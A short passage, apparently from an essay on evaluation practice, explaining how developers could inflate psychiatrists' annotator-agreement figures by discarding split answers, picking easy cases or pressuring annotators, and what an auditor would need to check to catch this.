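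The risk that developers will game the figures is harder to remove. If customers start to compare agreement figures, a developer could drop 150 of the 300 split answers as "unclear". The share of pairs that agree would rise from 83% to 90%, even though no psychiatrist had changed her mind. The developer could also fill the set with easy cases, or warn annotators that they will lose work if they disagree. Recording the number of discarded answers would expose the first trick but not the other two. To detect those, an auditor would need to see a random sample of the original ratings and speak to some of the psychiatrists, including the two who were removed, and their contracts would have to allow them to talk.
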